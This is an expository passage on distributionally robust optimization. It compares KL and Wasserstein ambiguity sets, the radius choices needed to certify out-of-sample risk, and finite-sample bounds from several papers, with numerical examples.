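Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, prove that the reversed ball, {Q : KL(P_n‖Q) ≤ r}, is optimal when the data take d possible values. (They use "reverse" for the other ball.) They allow any continuous function of P_n as a predictor of cost, whether or not it comes from a worst case. They require the probability that the true cost exceeds the predicted cost to fall at least as fast as e^(−rn) under every possible P. Among all predictors that meet this requirement,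 the worst case over the reversed ball gives the lowest predicted cost for every decision and every sample.

Both halves of the proof use Sanov's theorem, by which the probability that P_n lands near some distribution P′ is about e^(−n·KL(P′‖P)).

- The reversed ball meets the constraint because the reported cost can be too low only if P lies outside the ball. Then KL(P_n‖P) > r, and the probability of this is at most (n + 1)^d · e^(−rn).
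- Suppose a rival function reports a lower cost at some P′. Take the worst-case distribution in the ball around P′ and move it slightly, to a Q with KL(P′‖Q) = r₂ < r whose cost still exceeds the rival's report. If the data come from Q, samples near P′ occur with probability about e^(−r₂n), and the rival's report is too low on all of them. That probability falls too slowly.

At r = 0.05 and an observed error of 10%, the reversed ball gives a worst-case error of 22.0% and the usual KL ball gives 20.7%. If the true error is just above 20.7%, the probability of observing an error of 10% or less is about e^(−0.041n), which at n = 200 is about six times e^(−0.05n).

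The result has three limits. First, the radius r is a fixed decay rate, and converting it to a confidence level through the bound (n + 1)^d · e^(−rn) is conservative. For six outcomes, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound gives r = 0.044, eight times the radius from the chi-squared approximation. Second, the proof requires finitely many outcomes. Third, "optimal" refers to the reported cost, and the theorem does not show that the resulting decision has a lower true cost than the one ERM chooses.

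*Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making* extends the large-deviations approach to data from several similar sources.

This 2025 paper replaces the divergence from the sample to a model with the smallest divergence from the sample to any model within a given distance of that model. The guarantee then also holds when the source of the data drifts by up to that distance.

### Smoothed sets for continuous data

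With continuous data, the reversed ball still gives a certificate for one decision fixed in advance, but Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) show in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the certificate can fail to hold for a whole class of decisions at once. If P is uniform on [−1, 1], then every radius r has a family of continuous losses, indexed by a number between 0 and 1, in which some member's true risk exceeds its worst-case risk over the ball with probability 1. For one family, this happens at the decision the learner picks whenever r is below log 2. The construction uses functions that oscillate fast enough to take low values at any finite set of points.

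To fix this, they let the sample points move a little before measuring the divergence. The smoothed set contains every Q for which some Q′ lies within Wasserstein distance ε of P_n and satisfies KL(Q′‖Q) ≤ r. Moving the points spreads the sample out, so the set can contain a continuous P. For any ε > 0, the probability that at least one certificate in the class fails falls at rate r. The proof requires a compact data space and upper semicontinuous losses, but no condition on the richness of H.

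The price appears in the finite-sample bound. Liu and colleagues state it for a variant that uses the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, under which all but a fraction ε of the probability may move by at most ε. The chance of failure is at most

(8/ε)^C · e^(−rn),

where C is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover the data space. For data in [0, 1] and ε = 0.1, C is 10, and 95% confidence needs r ≈ 47/n. For data in a ten-dimensional unit cube, C is at least 4 trillion, and r stays above 1 until n passes 17 trillion. The complexity of the data space has replaced the complexity of the class. Choosing a smaller ε brings the set closer to the least conservative one but makes C larger.

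### Does the learned predictor beat ERM?

A certificate makes the reported risk trustworthy, but a learner could also run ERM and add a margin afterwards. The stronger claim for the robust objective is that minimising it yields a better predictor. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, with high probability,

R(P, ĥ) ≤ min over h of { R(P, h) + 2√(2ρ·Var(h)/n) } + a term of order ρ/n,

where Var(h) is the variance of the loss of h. Standard bounds for ERM have M·R(P, h) in place of the variance. If the best predictor has risk 0.30 and a loss with standard deviation 0.05, the leading term shrinks by a factor of about 11, up to constants. Penalising the sample standard deviation directly would do the same, but that objective is generally not convex, whereas the robust one is convex whenever the loss is.

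Comparing two upper bounds doesn't prove that one method is better, so the paper also constructs a case where ERM does worse. The data are −1, 0 or 1, where 0 has probability 1/√n and the other two are equally likely. The loss of an estimate θ is |θ − x| − |x|, and the best estimate is 0, whose loss is always 0. ERM picks 1 or −1 whenever one of them makes up more than half of the sample, which happens about 32% of the time for large n and gives an excess risk of 1/√n. At θ = 1 the loss has a standard deviation near 1, so the robust objective adds a penalty that chance variation in the sample almost never offsets. The robust learner's excess risk is at most 45·log n/n with probability at least 1 − 4/n. The paper calls the example "somewhat contrived", and this bound falls below ERM's 1/√n only when n exceeds about 330,000.

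In smooth problems with a unique optimum, ERM does better than the robust learner. The penalty moves the solution by order 1/√n, towards parameters where the loss varies less. Because risk is flat at its minimum, this shift adds only order 1/n to the excess risk, but ERM's own excess risk is also of that order. For estimating the mean of an exponential variable with mean 1 under the loss (θ − x)²/2, with ρ = 1.35, the limit theorem in the same paper gives an expected excess risk of 1.18/n for the robust learner and 0.50/n for ERM. Linear regression with Gaussian noise is an exception, since the shift vanishes by symmetry and the two methods perform equally well.

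This is a general pattern. In the limit, n times ERM's excess risk behaves like W²/2 for a centred normal W, and n times the robust learner's behaves like (W + a)²/2, where a is the shift. Since W and −W have the same distribution, the second is larger on average by a²/2, and no risk-averse decision-maker would prefer it. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (2021) argues against a gain in these terms, using second-order stochastic dominance, the ranking on which all risk-averse decision-makers agree. With 0–1 loss, the robust learner offers no gain at any sample size, because ERM already minimises the empirical robust risk.

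The limit assumes a smooth problem and a sample large enough for the limit to apply. The median example violates both assumptions because its distribution changes with n. Duchi and Namkoong also report experiments, but they acknowledge that it remains hard to identify in general when the robust learner beats ERM. In their simulation, the loss has its smallest variance at the best parameter, a setting they describe as favourable to the method, and the robust learner beat ERM at every sample size.

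The tests on real data used logistic loss and measured classification error. One task was to predict whether the HIV-1 protease cuts a given protein fragment, with 6,590 examples, 1,360 of them positive. Raising ρ from 0 to 10,000 lowered the test error from 6.39% to 5.67%. Error on the rare positive class fell from 18.8% to 14.7%, while error on the common class rose from 3.17% to 3.32%. The average logistic loss, which the method is supposed to control, rose from 0.17 to 0.30. On the Reuters news corpus, with about 80,000 training documents, ρ = 100,000 raised recall on the rarest category from 67.6% to 76.8% and lowered precision by 2.4 points.

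These radii are larger than sampling error requires. The protein task has about 5,900 training examples, so ρ = 10,000 gives a radius ρ/n of about 1.7. The radius in the Reuters task is about 1.2. A 95% certificate for a single predictor would need a ρ of about 1.35. The gains on rare classes therefore come from balls of the size one would choose to guard against a change in the mix of cases.

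## Wasserstein balls as protection against sampling error

Unlike a KL or chi-squared ball, a Wasserstein ball around P_n can contain a continuous P, which can be enough on its own to give a certificate for every predictor. However, the ball needs a large radius to contain P when the data have many dimensions. Later theorems give certificates for much smaller balls that do not contain P, but they require assumptions about the loss and often have very large constants.

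### The radius that covers P

*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* takes its radius from a concentration theorem by Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin. The data are vectors in d dimensions with light tails, meaning that E_P[exp(‖Z‖^a)] is finite for some a > 1, as it is for all bounded data. Then for every r up to 1, and every d except 2 (where a slightly more complicated inequality holds),

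Pr(W_1(P, P_n) ≥ r) ≤ c_1 · exp(−c_2 · n · r^max(d, 2)).

The constants c_1 and c_2 depend only on d and the tails. Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for r gives the radius, once n is large enough to make it at most 1:

ρ = (log(c_1/δ) / (c_2 n))^(1/max(d, 2)).

The resulting certificate holds even for discontinuous losses. Raising the confidence level enlarges the radius only slightly, because log(1/δ) sits under the d-th root. In dimension 10, going from 95% to 99.999% confidence enlarges it by at most 15%. The same root makes the radius shrink slowly as the sample grows, so halving it in dimension 10 takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as much data.

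Coverage does not guarantee that the certificate is finite. Suppose that P puts all its probability at 0 and the loss is z². The empirical distribution then always equals P. But the Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius ρ around it contains distributions that put probability ρ/r at distance r from 0 and the rest at 0. Their risk is ρr, which grows without bound as r increases, so the certificate is infinite at every positive radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that, for losses that are upper semicontinuous and grow at most linearly, the minimised worst-case value converges to the smallest true risk, provided δ shrinks with n at a suitable rate, such as e^(−√n).

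### Why no proof can improve the rate

The slow rate comes from the Wasserstein distance itself. Turning P into P_n requires moving every bit of probability at least as far as the nearest training example, which is far away in high dimensions.

Let P be uniform on a cube of side s, and let v_d be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Balls of radius r around the n examples have a total volume of at most n·v_d·r^d, so at least a fraction 1 − n·v_d·(r/s)^d of P lies further than r from every example. Adding this up over all r gives

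W_1(P, P_n) ≥ (d/(d + 1)) · s · (n·v_d)^(−1/d).

The inequality holds for every possible sample, even the best n points that someone who knew P could choose. The table uses n = 10,000 and s = √12, which gives each coordinate a variance of 1.

| Dimension d | Typical error of the sample mean | Distance from P to P_n, at least | Data needed to halve that lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 4 times |
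| 5 | 0.022 | 0.33 | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.032 | 1.1 | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 0.10 | 7.8 | about 10^30 times |

Halving the error of the sample mean takes four times as much data in every dimension.

A theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein explains the difference between the two middle columns. W_1(P, P_n) equals the largest value of E_P[g] − E_{P_n}[g] over all functions g whose slope never exceeds 1. One such function is the distance to the nearest training example. Its average is 0 over the sample, but under P it is the large number in the third column. A ball that contains P must have a radius at least as large as this difference, even though no sensible learner would use the function as a loss. Metrics that compare averages over a smaller collection of functions, such as the kernel metrics discussed later, avoid the slow rate.

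The n^(−1/d) rate describes hard distributions and small distances. Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti (2026), in *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance*, note that in practice the Wasserstein distance often falls faster while it is still large, and approaches this rate only when n is very large. Data that lie close to a low-dimensional surface are also much easier to cover than data that fill a cube.

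### Linear losses need only the sample mean

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call their radius over-conservative, partly because the certificate can bound the out-of-sample loss even when the ball does not contain the true distribution. They advise choosing the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation. For linear losses, a much smaller ball can be enough.

Let the loss of a weight vector θ be θ·z, let the data range over the whole of d-dimensional space, and take a ball of order 1. Moving an example by a vector v raises its loss by θ·v, which is at most ‖θ‖_*·‖v‖. Here ‖·‖_* is the dual norm, which for Euclidean distance is just the length of θ. A transport budget of ρ can therefore raise the average loss by at most ρ‖θ‖_*. Shifting every example by the same vector, of length ρ and in the best direction, achieves this, so

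R_ρ(P_n, θ) = θ·μ̂ + ρ‖θ‖_*,

where μ̂ is the sample mean. The true risk is θ·μ, with μ the true mean. It exceeds θ·μ̂ by at most ‖θ‖_*·‖μ − μ̂‖, and for some θ by exactly that much. So the certificate holds for all weight vectors at once exactly when ρ is at least ‖μ − μ̂‖, the error in the sample mean.

With d = 100, n = 10,000 and uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, that error is typically √(d/n) = 0.10, and it is below about 0.11 in 95% of samples. The coverage rate n^(−1/d) is 0.91 without its constant, and for the cube in the table the ball contains P only if its radius is at least 7.8. A ball of radius 0.11 therefore gives a valid certificate for every linear loss, even though its radius is about 70 times too small to contain P.

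In the linear case, the radius still grows like √d because the guarantee holds for all weight vectors simultaneously. For a single θ fixed in advance, only the error in one direction matters, and a radius of 1.645/√n = 0.016 is enough for 95% confidence.

In many models, including support vector machines, linear regression and portfolio choice, the loss depends on the inputs only through a score θ·x. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Li and Mao, 2022) proves bounds for such models with a radius of order n^(−1/2), for balls of any order p. The results also cover objectives other than an expected loss, such as CVaR.

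### Covering the best parameter instead of P

*Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, 2016) gave the first general rule for choosing a radius without requiring the ball to contain the true distribution P. The ball must instead contain some distribution under which β*, the best parameter under P, is optimal. That distribution need not resemble P in any other respect.

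When a mean is estimated by least squares, the best parameter is the true mean μ, which is optimal under any distribution with mean μ. The ball therefore only has to contain one such distribution. Shifting every example by μ − μ̂ gives the nearest one to the sample, so the ball needs a radius of ‖μ − μ̂‖, the same as for linear losses. Empirical likelihood is similar, but it reweights the examples instead of moving them.

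In linear regression, β* is optimal under Q when the prediction error is uncorrelated with the inputs (E_Q[(Y − β*·X)X] = 0). Blanchet and colleagues define the profile function as the smallest transport cost from P_n to a distribution with this property. They set the allowed cost at the function's 95% quantile, which they approximate using a limit theorem. With 95% probability, the ball then contains a distribution for which β* is optimal. The corresponding distance is of order n^(−1/2) for fixed d.

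If the inputs can move at a squared-distance cost and the responses cannot move, robust least squares turns out to be a familiar method. It minimises

√(mean squared error) + λ‖β‖_1,

known as the square-root LASSO, when one measures distance by the largest change in any coordinate. The penalty λ is exactly the radius. For high-dimensional problems the paper recommends

λ = (π/(π − 2)) · Φ^(−1)(1 − α/(2d)) / √n,

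where Φ^(−1) is the normal quantile function and 1 − α the confidence level. At d = 100, n = 10,000 and 95% confidence this is 0.096. At d = 10,000 it is still only 0.126, because the formula grows like the square root of log d. In experiments from 2016 this penalty performed about as well as one chosen by cross-validation, without refitting the model for many candidate values.

The guarantee places β* in a confidence region that also contains the robust solution. It doesn't certify that the reported worst-case risk is an upper bound on the true risk, because the risk may be lower under the distribution that makes β* optimal than under P. Blanchet and colleagues do derive a result for the optimal risk, with an error of order n^(−1/2). Most of the theory is asymptotic, and the general limit theorems keep the dimension fixed while n grows.

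### Finite samples, with a small remainder

Gao, in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves certificates for finite n and balls of order between 1 and 2. The main assumption is about P. For some constant τ,

W_p(Q, P) ≤ √(τ · KL(Q‖P)) for every Q.

Under a transportation inequality, any distribution far from the data distribution P in Wasserstein distance is also far from it in KL divergence. For the Wasserstein distance of order p = 1, the inequality holds exactly when P has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, so it holds for all bounded data. For p = 2 it is much more demanding. Strongly log-concave densities satisfy it, but data in completely separate clusters do not.

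The assumption links sampling error to transport. Suppose the average loss on the sample falls short of the true risk by ε. By a large-deviation bound, this has probability at most e^(−n·KL(Q‖P)), where Q is the distribution closest to P in KL divergence among those under which the risk is lower by ε. Such a Q lies at some Wasserstein distance r or more from P, so the assumption makes its divergence at least r²/τ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the true risk exceeds the sample average by at most

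the largest fall in risk that any distribution within √(τt/n) of P can produce.

For a loss with slope at most L and p = 1, that fall is at most L·√(τt/n). Gao's argument then requires the empirical robust risk to exceed the sample average by at least this amount. This holds when the data space is unbounded and the loss approaches its steepest slope far from the origin, as the hinge loss of a linear classifier does. The certificate for a single loss is then exact, meaning that the empirical robust risk needs no added term.

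Extending this to a whole class introduces the remainder. With d parameters, a covering argument gives a radius of order √(d/n), up to logarithms, and a remainder of order 1/n for p = 1 or d/n for p = 2. For p = 2, the losses must also have gradients that change at a bounded rate. The penalty is then the radius times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss, which is at most the radius times the steepest slope.

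Losses whose slope depends on the direction need a bigger ball. Suppose that in the newsvendor problem unsold stock costs 1 per unit and unmet demand costs 9. The worst case around the sample may be able to increase the loss only along the gentler slope, so Gao multiplies the radius by the ratio of the two costs, here 9.

### Exact certificates and the critical radius

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) removed the remainder for balls of order 2 in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*. They assume that the data lie in a bounded convex set, that the losses are twice differentiable with bounded, uniformly Lipschitz derivatives, and that the mean squared gradient of the loss has a positive lower bound over the class. The certificate is then exact for every predictor at once, at any radius between a constant times n^(−1/2) and an upper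 limit that does not shrink with n.

The upper limit on the radius comes from a quantity called the critical radius. Beyond it, the ball is large enough to allow all of P's mass to move to the points where some loss in the class is greatest, so the robust risk of that predictor is its maximum loss, whatever P is. The theorem allows radii up to about half the critical radius under an extra condition on how the losses behave near their maxima. Without that condition, the same guarantee holds for radii up to a smaller constant.

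Because the radius ρ does not have to shrink as n grows, one ball can allow for both sampling error and distribution shift. If ρ_n is the minimal radius, of order n^(−1/2), the empirical robust risk bounds the risk under every Q whose squared distance from P is at most ρ(ρ − ρ_n). With ρ = 0.5 and ρ_n = 0.1, it covers shifts of size up to about 0.45. An argument by the triangle inequality would instead require a radius equal to the shift plus the full coverage radius. Azizian and colleagues also bound the empirical robust risk from above by the true robust risk, with ρ(ρ + ρ_n) in place of ρ². How well a learner can minimise the true robust risk is a question about balls of fixed size.

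Without the gradient condition, an order-2 ball of radius n^(−1/2) can fail to cover the sampling error. Suppose half of P sits at 0 and half at 10, and the loss is 0 until just before 10, where it rises smoothly to 1 and levels off. The true risk is 0.5, and with 10,000 examples the sample average is typically off by 0.005. To raise the average by 0.005, the worst-case distribution has to move a probability of 0.005 from 0 almost to 10. The squared-distance cost is about 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, so the radius has to be about 0.71. With 100 times as much data, the sampling error falls by a factor of 10, but the required radius falls only by a factor of √10, to 0.22, so it shrinks like n^(−1/4). An order-1 ball needs a radius of about 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 at 10,000 examples, and this radius shrinks like n^(−1/2).

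Le and Malick drop the gradient condition. They allow any continuous transport cost on a compact space and any compact class of continuous losses that is not too rich. Such classes include neural networks with non-smooth activations, provided the weights are bounded. Their certificate is exact whenever the allowed transport cost exceeds α/√n, for some constant α. To compare this with the earlier results, suppose the cost is the squared distance. An allowed cost of order n^(−1/2) then corresponds to a distance of order n^(−1/4), the order needed in the two-cluster example. For smooth losses with non-vanishing gradients, the order-2 ball of Azizian and colleagues is much smaller.

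The ball's extra size makes the certificate looser. For a loss of slope at most L and a transport cost equal to the p-th power of the distance, Le and Malick show that the empirical robust risk exceeds the true risk by at most L·(ρ + α/√n)^(1/p), where ρ is the allowed transport cost. At the smallest permitted ρ, this bound is of order n^(−1/2) for p = 1 and n^(−1/4) for p = 2.

### How sampling error disappears into the radius

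The proof by Le and Malick starts from the dual, in which the empirical robust risk is the minimum over λ of λρ + E_{P_n}[φ_λ], with φ_λ the inflated loss. Write G(λ) = E_P[φ_λ] − E_{P_n}[φ_λ] for the sampling error in its average. For every λ > 0,

λρ + E_{P_n}[φ_λ] = λ(ρ − G(λ)/λ) + E_P[φ_λ].

Suppose G(λ)/λ is at most α/√n for every λ that matters and every loss in the class. The right side is then at least λ(ρ − α/√n) + E_P[φ_λ]. Minimising over λ turns this into the dual of a robust risk centred at P, with a smaller radius:

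R_ρ(P_n, h) ≥ R_{ρ−α/√n}(P, h) ≥ R(P, h).

The certificate is exact because dividing G(λ) by λ turns it into a reduction in the radius. An ordinary uniform convergence argument would leave G(λ) as a remainder.

The division works only if the best λ stays away from 0, so the ball must be too small to allow every example to be moved to a point of highest loss. The critical radius in this setting is the average transport cost of that move, for the loss in the class where it is smallest. Le and Malick prove that for radii up to about a quarter of the critical radius, the best λ is at least some λ_low > 0 for all losses simultaneously, with high probability. This is difficult because the best λ can jump as the loss changes, and they handle the jumps with tools from non-smooth analysis and the compactness of the class. Larger radii need no separate proof, because the empirical robust risk never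 decreases as the ball grows.

The class cannot contain a constant loss, because every point maximises such a loss and its critical radius is therefore 0. In logistic regression, a zero weight vector gives a constant loss, so the theorem excludes that vector and a neighbourhood around it. The certificate holds trivially for the zero vector, since its risk is the same under every distribution.

Both papers extend their results to balls with entropic regularisation, which replaces the supremum inside φ_λ with a smooth average and makes the problem easier to solve. The regularised guarantee is no longer exact. Azizian and colleagues, for example, bound the average loss after adding Gaussian noise to the data, instead of the risk itself.

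### What the constants hide

A rate of n^(−1/2) is of little use if the constant in front is in the hundreds. Gao gives an explicit formula for linear predictors, in which the radius depends on d only through the size of the inputs. For the cube from the table with d = 100 and n = 10,000, the hinge loss, and weight vectors of length at most 1, the formula gives a radius of about 1.1 and a remainder of 0.04 at 95% confidence. A classifier with all weights zero has a hinge loss of exactly 1, and for any weight vector of length 1 the penalty alone exceeds that. Reducing the radius to 0.11, which was enough for linear losses at 10,000 examples, takes about a million examples. The radius also still depends on the dimension in this example, because the formula contains a quantity that is at least E‖X‖², which is 100 here.

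The constants of Le and Malick are also explicit, so we can try the theorem on a case with a known answer. Let P be uniform on [0, 1], let the cost be the distance, and let the class contain one predictor with loss z. The losses are at most 1, the critical radius is 0.5 and the best possible λ_low is about 0.5. At 95% confidence, α is then about 587, and the theorem applies only when n exceeds about 24 million. The radius at that sample size is 0.12.

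This one predictor actually requires a radius of only 0.47/√n, or about 0.0001 at 24 million examples. Even a ball that covers the true distribution can have a far smaller radius than the dimension-free one in this example. In one dimension, W_1(P, P_n) is the area between the true and empirical distribution functions, and by a classical inequality it is below 1.36/√n with 95% probability. With these constants and 24 million examples, the dimension-free radius is smaller than the bare rate n^(−1/d) only when d is above about 8.

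The estimates are worse for logistic regression. Le and Malick bound λ_low from below by ω/(8(1 + e^(DΩ))), where D is the diameter of the data and ω and Ω are the smallest and largest squared lengths of the weight vectors. With D = 10 and weight vectors of length 1, this is about 1/176,000. Since α grows like 1/λ_low², the theorem requires more than 10^22 examples with these estimates.

Small balls may still work in practice despite numbers like these. In the one-predictor example a tiny ball works well, and the loss comes from the proof, which takes the worst value of each quantity separately. Le and Malick list the constants among the limitations of their work, and suggest exploiting the structure of particular models or the fact that training selects only a small set of predictors. Azizian and colleagues leave the constants of their main theorem inside order notation, so they can't be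 tested in the same way. For now, the theorems establish how the radius should scale with n, but its actual value has to be found by other means.

### Computing a coverage radius from the data

A coverage radius that depends only on n and d must allow for the hardest possible P. Figueiredo and colleagues instead compute a radius from the sample. They cluster part of the data to divide the space into M regions, and represent each region by one point. They use the share of the remaining examples in each region to compute an exact binomial confidence interval for the region's probability. They then solve an optimisation problem to find the largest transport cost between the clustered sample and any distribution whose region probabilities lie in these intervals. The size of the problem depends on M and not on n. The solution gives the radius of a ball, centred at the clustered sample, that contains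 P with the chosen confidence, so it yields a certificate for every loss.

On MiniBooNE, a particle-physics dataset with 50 features and about 125,000 examples, the new method with 100 regions gives an order-2 radius of 0.53 at a failure probability of one in a million, while the standard formula gives 11.77. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the data lie in a cube of side 1 with diameter 7.1, so a radius of 7.1 is always large enough. On a gas-turbine emissions dataset with 11 features, where the diameter is 3.3, the new method gives 0.76 and the standard formula 2.96.

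The radius of 0.53 implies that the MiniBooNE data are far more concentrated than a uniform distribution on that cube, which by the volume argument above is at least 1.6 from any distribution on 100 points. The method cannot beat the n^(−1/d) rate when data fill the space. It also needs a known bounded region that contains P, and it does worse than the standard formula in very low dimensions with very large samples. For a loss of slope 1, a radius of 0.53 still allows the certificate to exceed the average loss by about half a unit, which may be too loose to use.

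### Sets that keep the draws independent

Some losses depend on several future draws. The total cost of running a warehouse for m weeks depends on the demand in each week, and the error of a control system depends on the noise at every step. If the draws are independent with a common distribution, an ordinary Wasserstein ball around their joint distribution is needlessly large, because it contains distributions in which the draws depend on each other.

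Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure*, restrict the set to joint distributions of m independent draws from a single Q, with Q in a Wasserstein ball. In one of their examples there are two draws, the ball's centre puts all its probability at 0, the cost is squared distance with budget ρ, and the loss is (x_1 − x_2)²/2. With independent draws the expected loss is the variance of Q, which is at most ρ. An ordinary Wasserstein ball of joint distributions, which doesn't require independence, needs a budget of 2ρ to contain all these pairs. That ball also contains a distribution in which the second draw is always the negative of the first and the expected loss is 2ρ, so requiring independence halves the worst-case loss.

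The size of the gain depends on the loss. For the sample variance of m draws, the ordinary ball overstates the worst case by a factor of m/(m − 1), which is 2 for the two draws in the example but only 1.11 for ten. If the loss is the squared sum of the draws, the two sets give the same answer, since the worst case is to shift every draw by the same amount.

The restricted set is harder to optimise over. A mixture of two product distributions is generally not a product distribution, so the set is not convex and the usual duality fails. Kharitenko and colleagues replace the original problem with a sequence of convex problems whose values decrease towards the true worst case, and they prove convergence when the loss is concave in the data.

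Independence does not reduce the radius needed for coverage. The restricted set contains the true joint distribution when the ball for a single draw contains P, which still requires a radius of order n^(−1/d) in high dimensions. In ordinary supervised learning, the loss involves one example at a time, so m is 1 and the restricted set is the usual Wasserstein ball.

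## Wasserstein balls of fixed size: learning the robust risk itself

A learner who expects the data to drift after training keeps the radius of the Wasserstein ball fixed as the sample grows. The goal is then to learn the robust risk around P, which depends on losses at points where no training example ever falls.

### Danger outside the support

The two predictors of Lee and Raginsky show how a sample can mislead a robust learner. P is uniform on [0, 1], the safe predictor always has loss 1, and the fragile one has loss 0 below 1 and a large loss α from 1 on. Take α = 100, a ball of order 1 and radius 0.001, and 20 training examples. The worst-case distribution in the ball around P is P with all the probability between 0.955 and 1 moved to 1, which gives the fragile predictor a robust risk of 4.5. The safe predictor has a robust risk of 1, so it is the right choice.

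The fragile predictor's empirical robust risk reaches 1 if the worst case can move probability 0.01 to the point 1. The largest example carries probability 0.05, so it can supply that much, but the move stays within the ball's radius of 0.001 only if the example lies within 0.1 of the point 1. The learner therefore keeps the fragile predictor whenever all 20 examples fall below 0.9, which has probability 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12.

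The radius affects both the chance of this mistake and its cost.

| Radius | Chance of keeping the fragile predictor | Robust excess risk if the learner keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 0.001 | 0.12 | 3.5 |
| 0.005 | 0.000001 | 9.0 |

The fragile predictor has the lower robust risk when the radius is below 0.00005. Above that, keeping it is a mistake, and a larger ball makes this mistake less likely but increases the excess robust risk when it happens.

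A complexity measure that depends only on losses on the support of P does not reflect the problem. On 20 examples, the Rademacher complexity of this two-member class is 0.088 whether α is 100 or a million, because the fragile predictor's loss is 0 at every point P can produce. Lee and Raginsky use this freedom to pick the worst α for each radius. With 20 examples and a 5% chance of error, the worst α is about 139 at radius 0.001, and the excess risk is 5.2. At radius 0.00001, the worst α is about 13,900 and the excess risk is 61. The excess risk falls from 3.7% to 0.4% of α, so its absolute growth comes from allowing a larger maximum loss.

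Lee and Raginsky therefore measure complexity by covering numbers in the sup norm, which compares losses at every point of the data space. If N(u) is the covering number at scale u, their measure is the entropy integral

𝒞 = ∫ √(log N(u)) du, over all u > 0.

The two predictors' losses differ by up to 99, so 𝒞 is 99·√(log 2) ≈ 82. The integral accounts for the danger, but it makes the excess-risk bounds below loose. Their term 48𝒞/√n falls below 1 only at about 16 million examples, although 29 examples are enough to bring the chance of a mistake below 5%.

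### A bound computed from the sample

Lee and Raginsky's three theorems on the robust risk assume a data space of finite diameter D and upper semicontinuous losses between 0 and M. Recall that the dual of the robust risk minimises λρ^p + E[φ_λ(Z)] over λ, the price of moving probability, where φ_λ is the inflated loss. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2t²), every predictor h satisfies

R_ρ(P, h) ≤ min over λ ≥ 0 of { (λ + 1)ρ^p + E_{P_n}[φ_λ(Z)] + M√(log(λ + 1)/n) } + (24𝒞 + Mt)/√n.

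The same inequality holds with P and P_n exchanged.

The proof fixes λ at a whole number k and bounds the sampling error of the inflated losses for all predictors at once. It then combines the bounds for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, giving each a failure probability proportional to 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, and dividing the failure probability this way adds only the term M√(log(λ + 1)/n) to the bound. If λ lies between two whole numbers, the proof rounds it up, which never raises the inflated loss but can add up to ρ^p to the budget term.

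A predictor's steepness thus affects the bound only through a logarithm. If the largest example is 0.9, the best λ for the fragile predictor is 1,000, and the factor √(log(λ + 1)) is 2.6. At 0.95 the best λ doubles to 2,000, but the factor rises only to 2.8. The extra ρ^p doesn't shrink with n, though it would with a grid finer than the whole numbers.

### Lipschitz losses

Suppose that every loss in the class changes by at most L per unit of distance. Low robust risk is then a reasonable goal, because R_ρ(P, h) exceeds the risk of h under any Q in the ball by at most 2Lρ. Lee and Raginsky prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust excess risk of ĥ is at most

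48𝒞/√n + 48·L·D^p/(√n·ρ^(p−1)) + 3M√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The middle term comes from a lemma that bounds the dual multiplier λ. At the minimising λ, the dual objective exceeds the ordinary risk by at least λρ^p, because the inflated loss is never below the original. It exceeds the ordinary risk by at most Lρ, because moving probability an average distance of ρ cannot raise the expected value of a loss of slope L by more than that. So the minimising λ is at most L/ρ^(p−1), and the proof only has to cover values of λ up to that bound.

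At p = 1 the cap is L, and the bound does not depend on the radius ρ. At p = 2 the cap grows like 1/ρ as the radius shrinks. With L = D = M = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the middle term of the bound is then 4,800/√n, so n must reach 2.3 billion examples before that term falls to 0.1.

This factor comes from a weakness in the proof rather than the difficulty of the problem. Applying the sample-based theorem to ĥ, and its mirror image to the best predictor, bounds the robust excess risk by 2ρ^p + 2M√(log(λ + 1)/n) + (48𝒞 + 2Mt)/√n, with λ at its cap. In the same example, the terms that involve the radius fall to 0.1 before n reaches 2,000. The Lipschitz theorem does worse because its proof integrates over scales up to the full length of λ's range, although the inflated loss never exceeds M. ERM is a simpler option for very small radii, since its predictor's robust excess risk is at most its ordinary excess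 risk plus Lρ. With ρ = 0.01 and L = 1, ignoring robustness adds at most 0.01 to the excess risk.

One of their corollaries applies the theorem to a single artificial neuron with d inputs, squared loss and p = 1. With tanh activation, inputs in the unit ball and responses between −1 and 1, the leading constant is 288√d + 1,536. For 100 inputs, the bound is about 4,400/√n. The loss never exceeds 4, so the bound is uninformative with fewer than about 1.2 million examples. A second corollary, for Gaussian kernels, contains the very large dimension-dependent factor that also makes the kernel bound of Zhou and Liu uninformative.

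### One well-behaved predictor is enough

The fragile predictor's loss jumps, so it is not Lipschitz, yet a robust learner with enough data still rejects it. Lee and Raginsky's third theorem covers such classes. It requires a single predictor h_0 in the class whose loss at z is at most C_0·d(z, z_0)^p, for some constant C_0 and some point z_0. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust excess risk of ĥ is then at most

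48𝒞/√n + 24·C_0·(2D)^p·(1 + (D/ρ)^p)/√n + 3M√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

In regression with squared loss, the predictor that always outputs 0 meets the condition at p = 2 with C_0 = 1. Its loss is y², which is at most the squared distance from (x, y) to a point (x_0, 0), because a difference in the inputs can only add to the distance.

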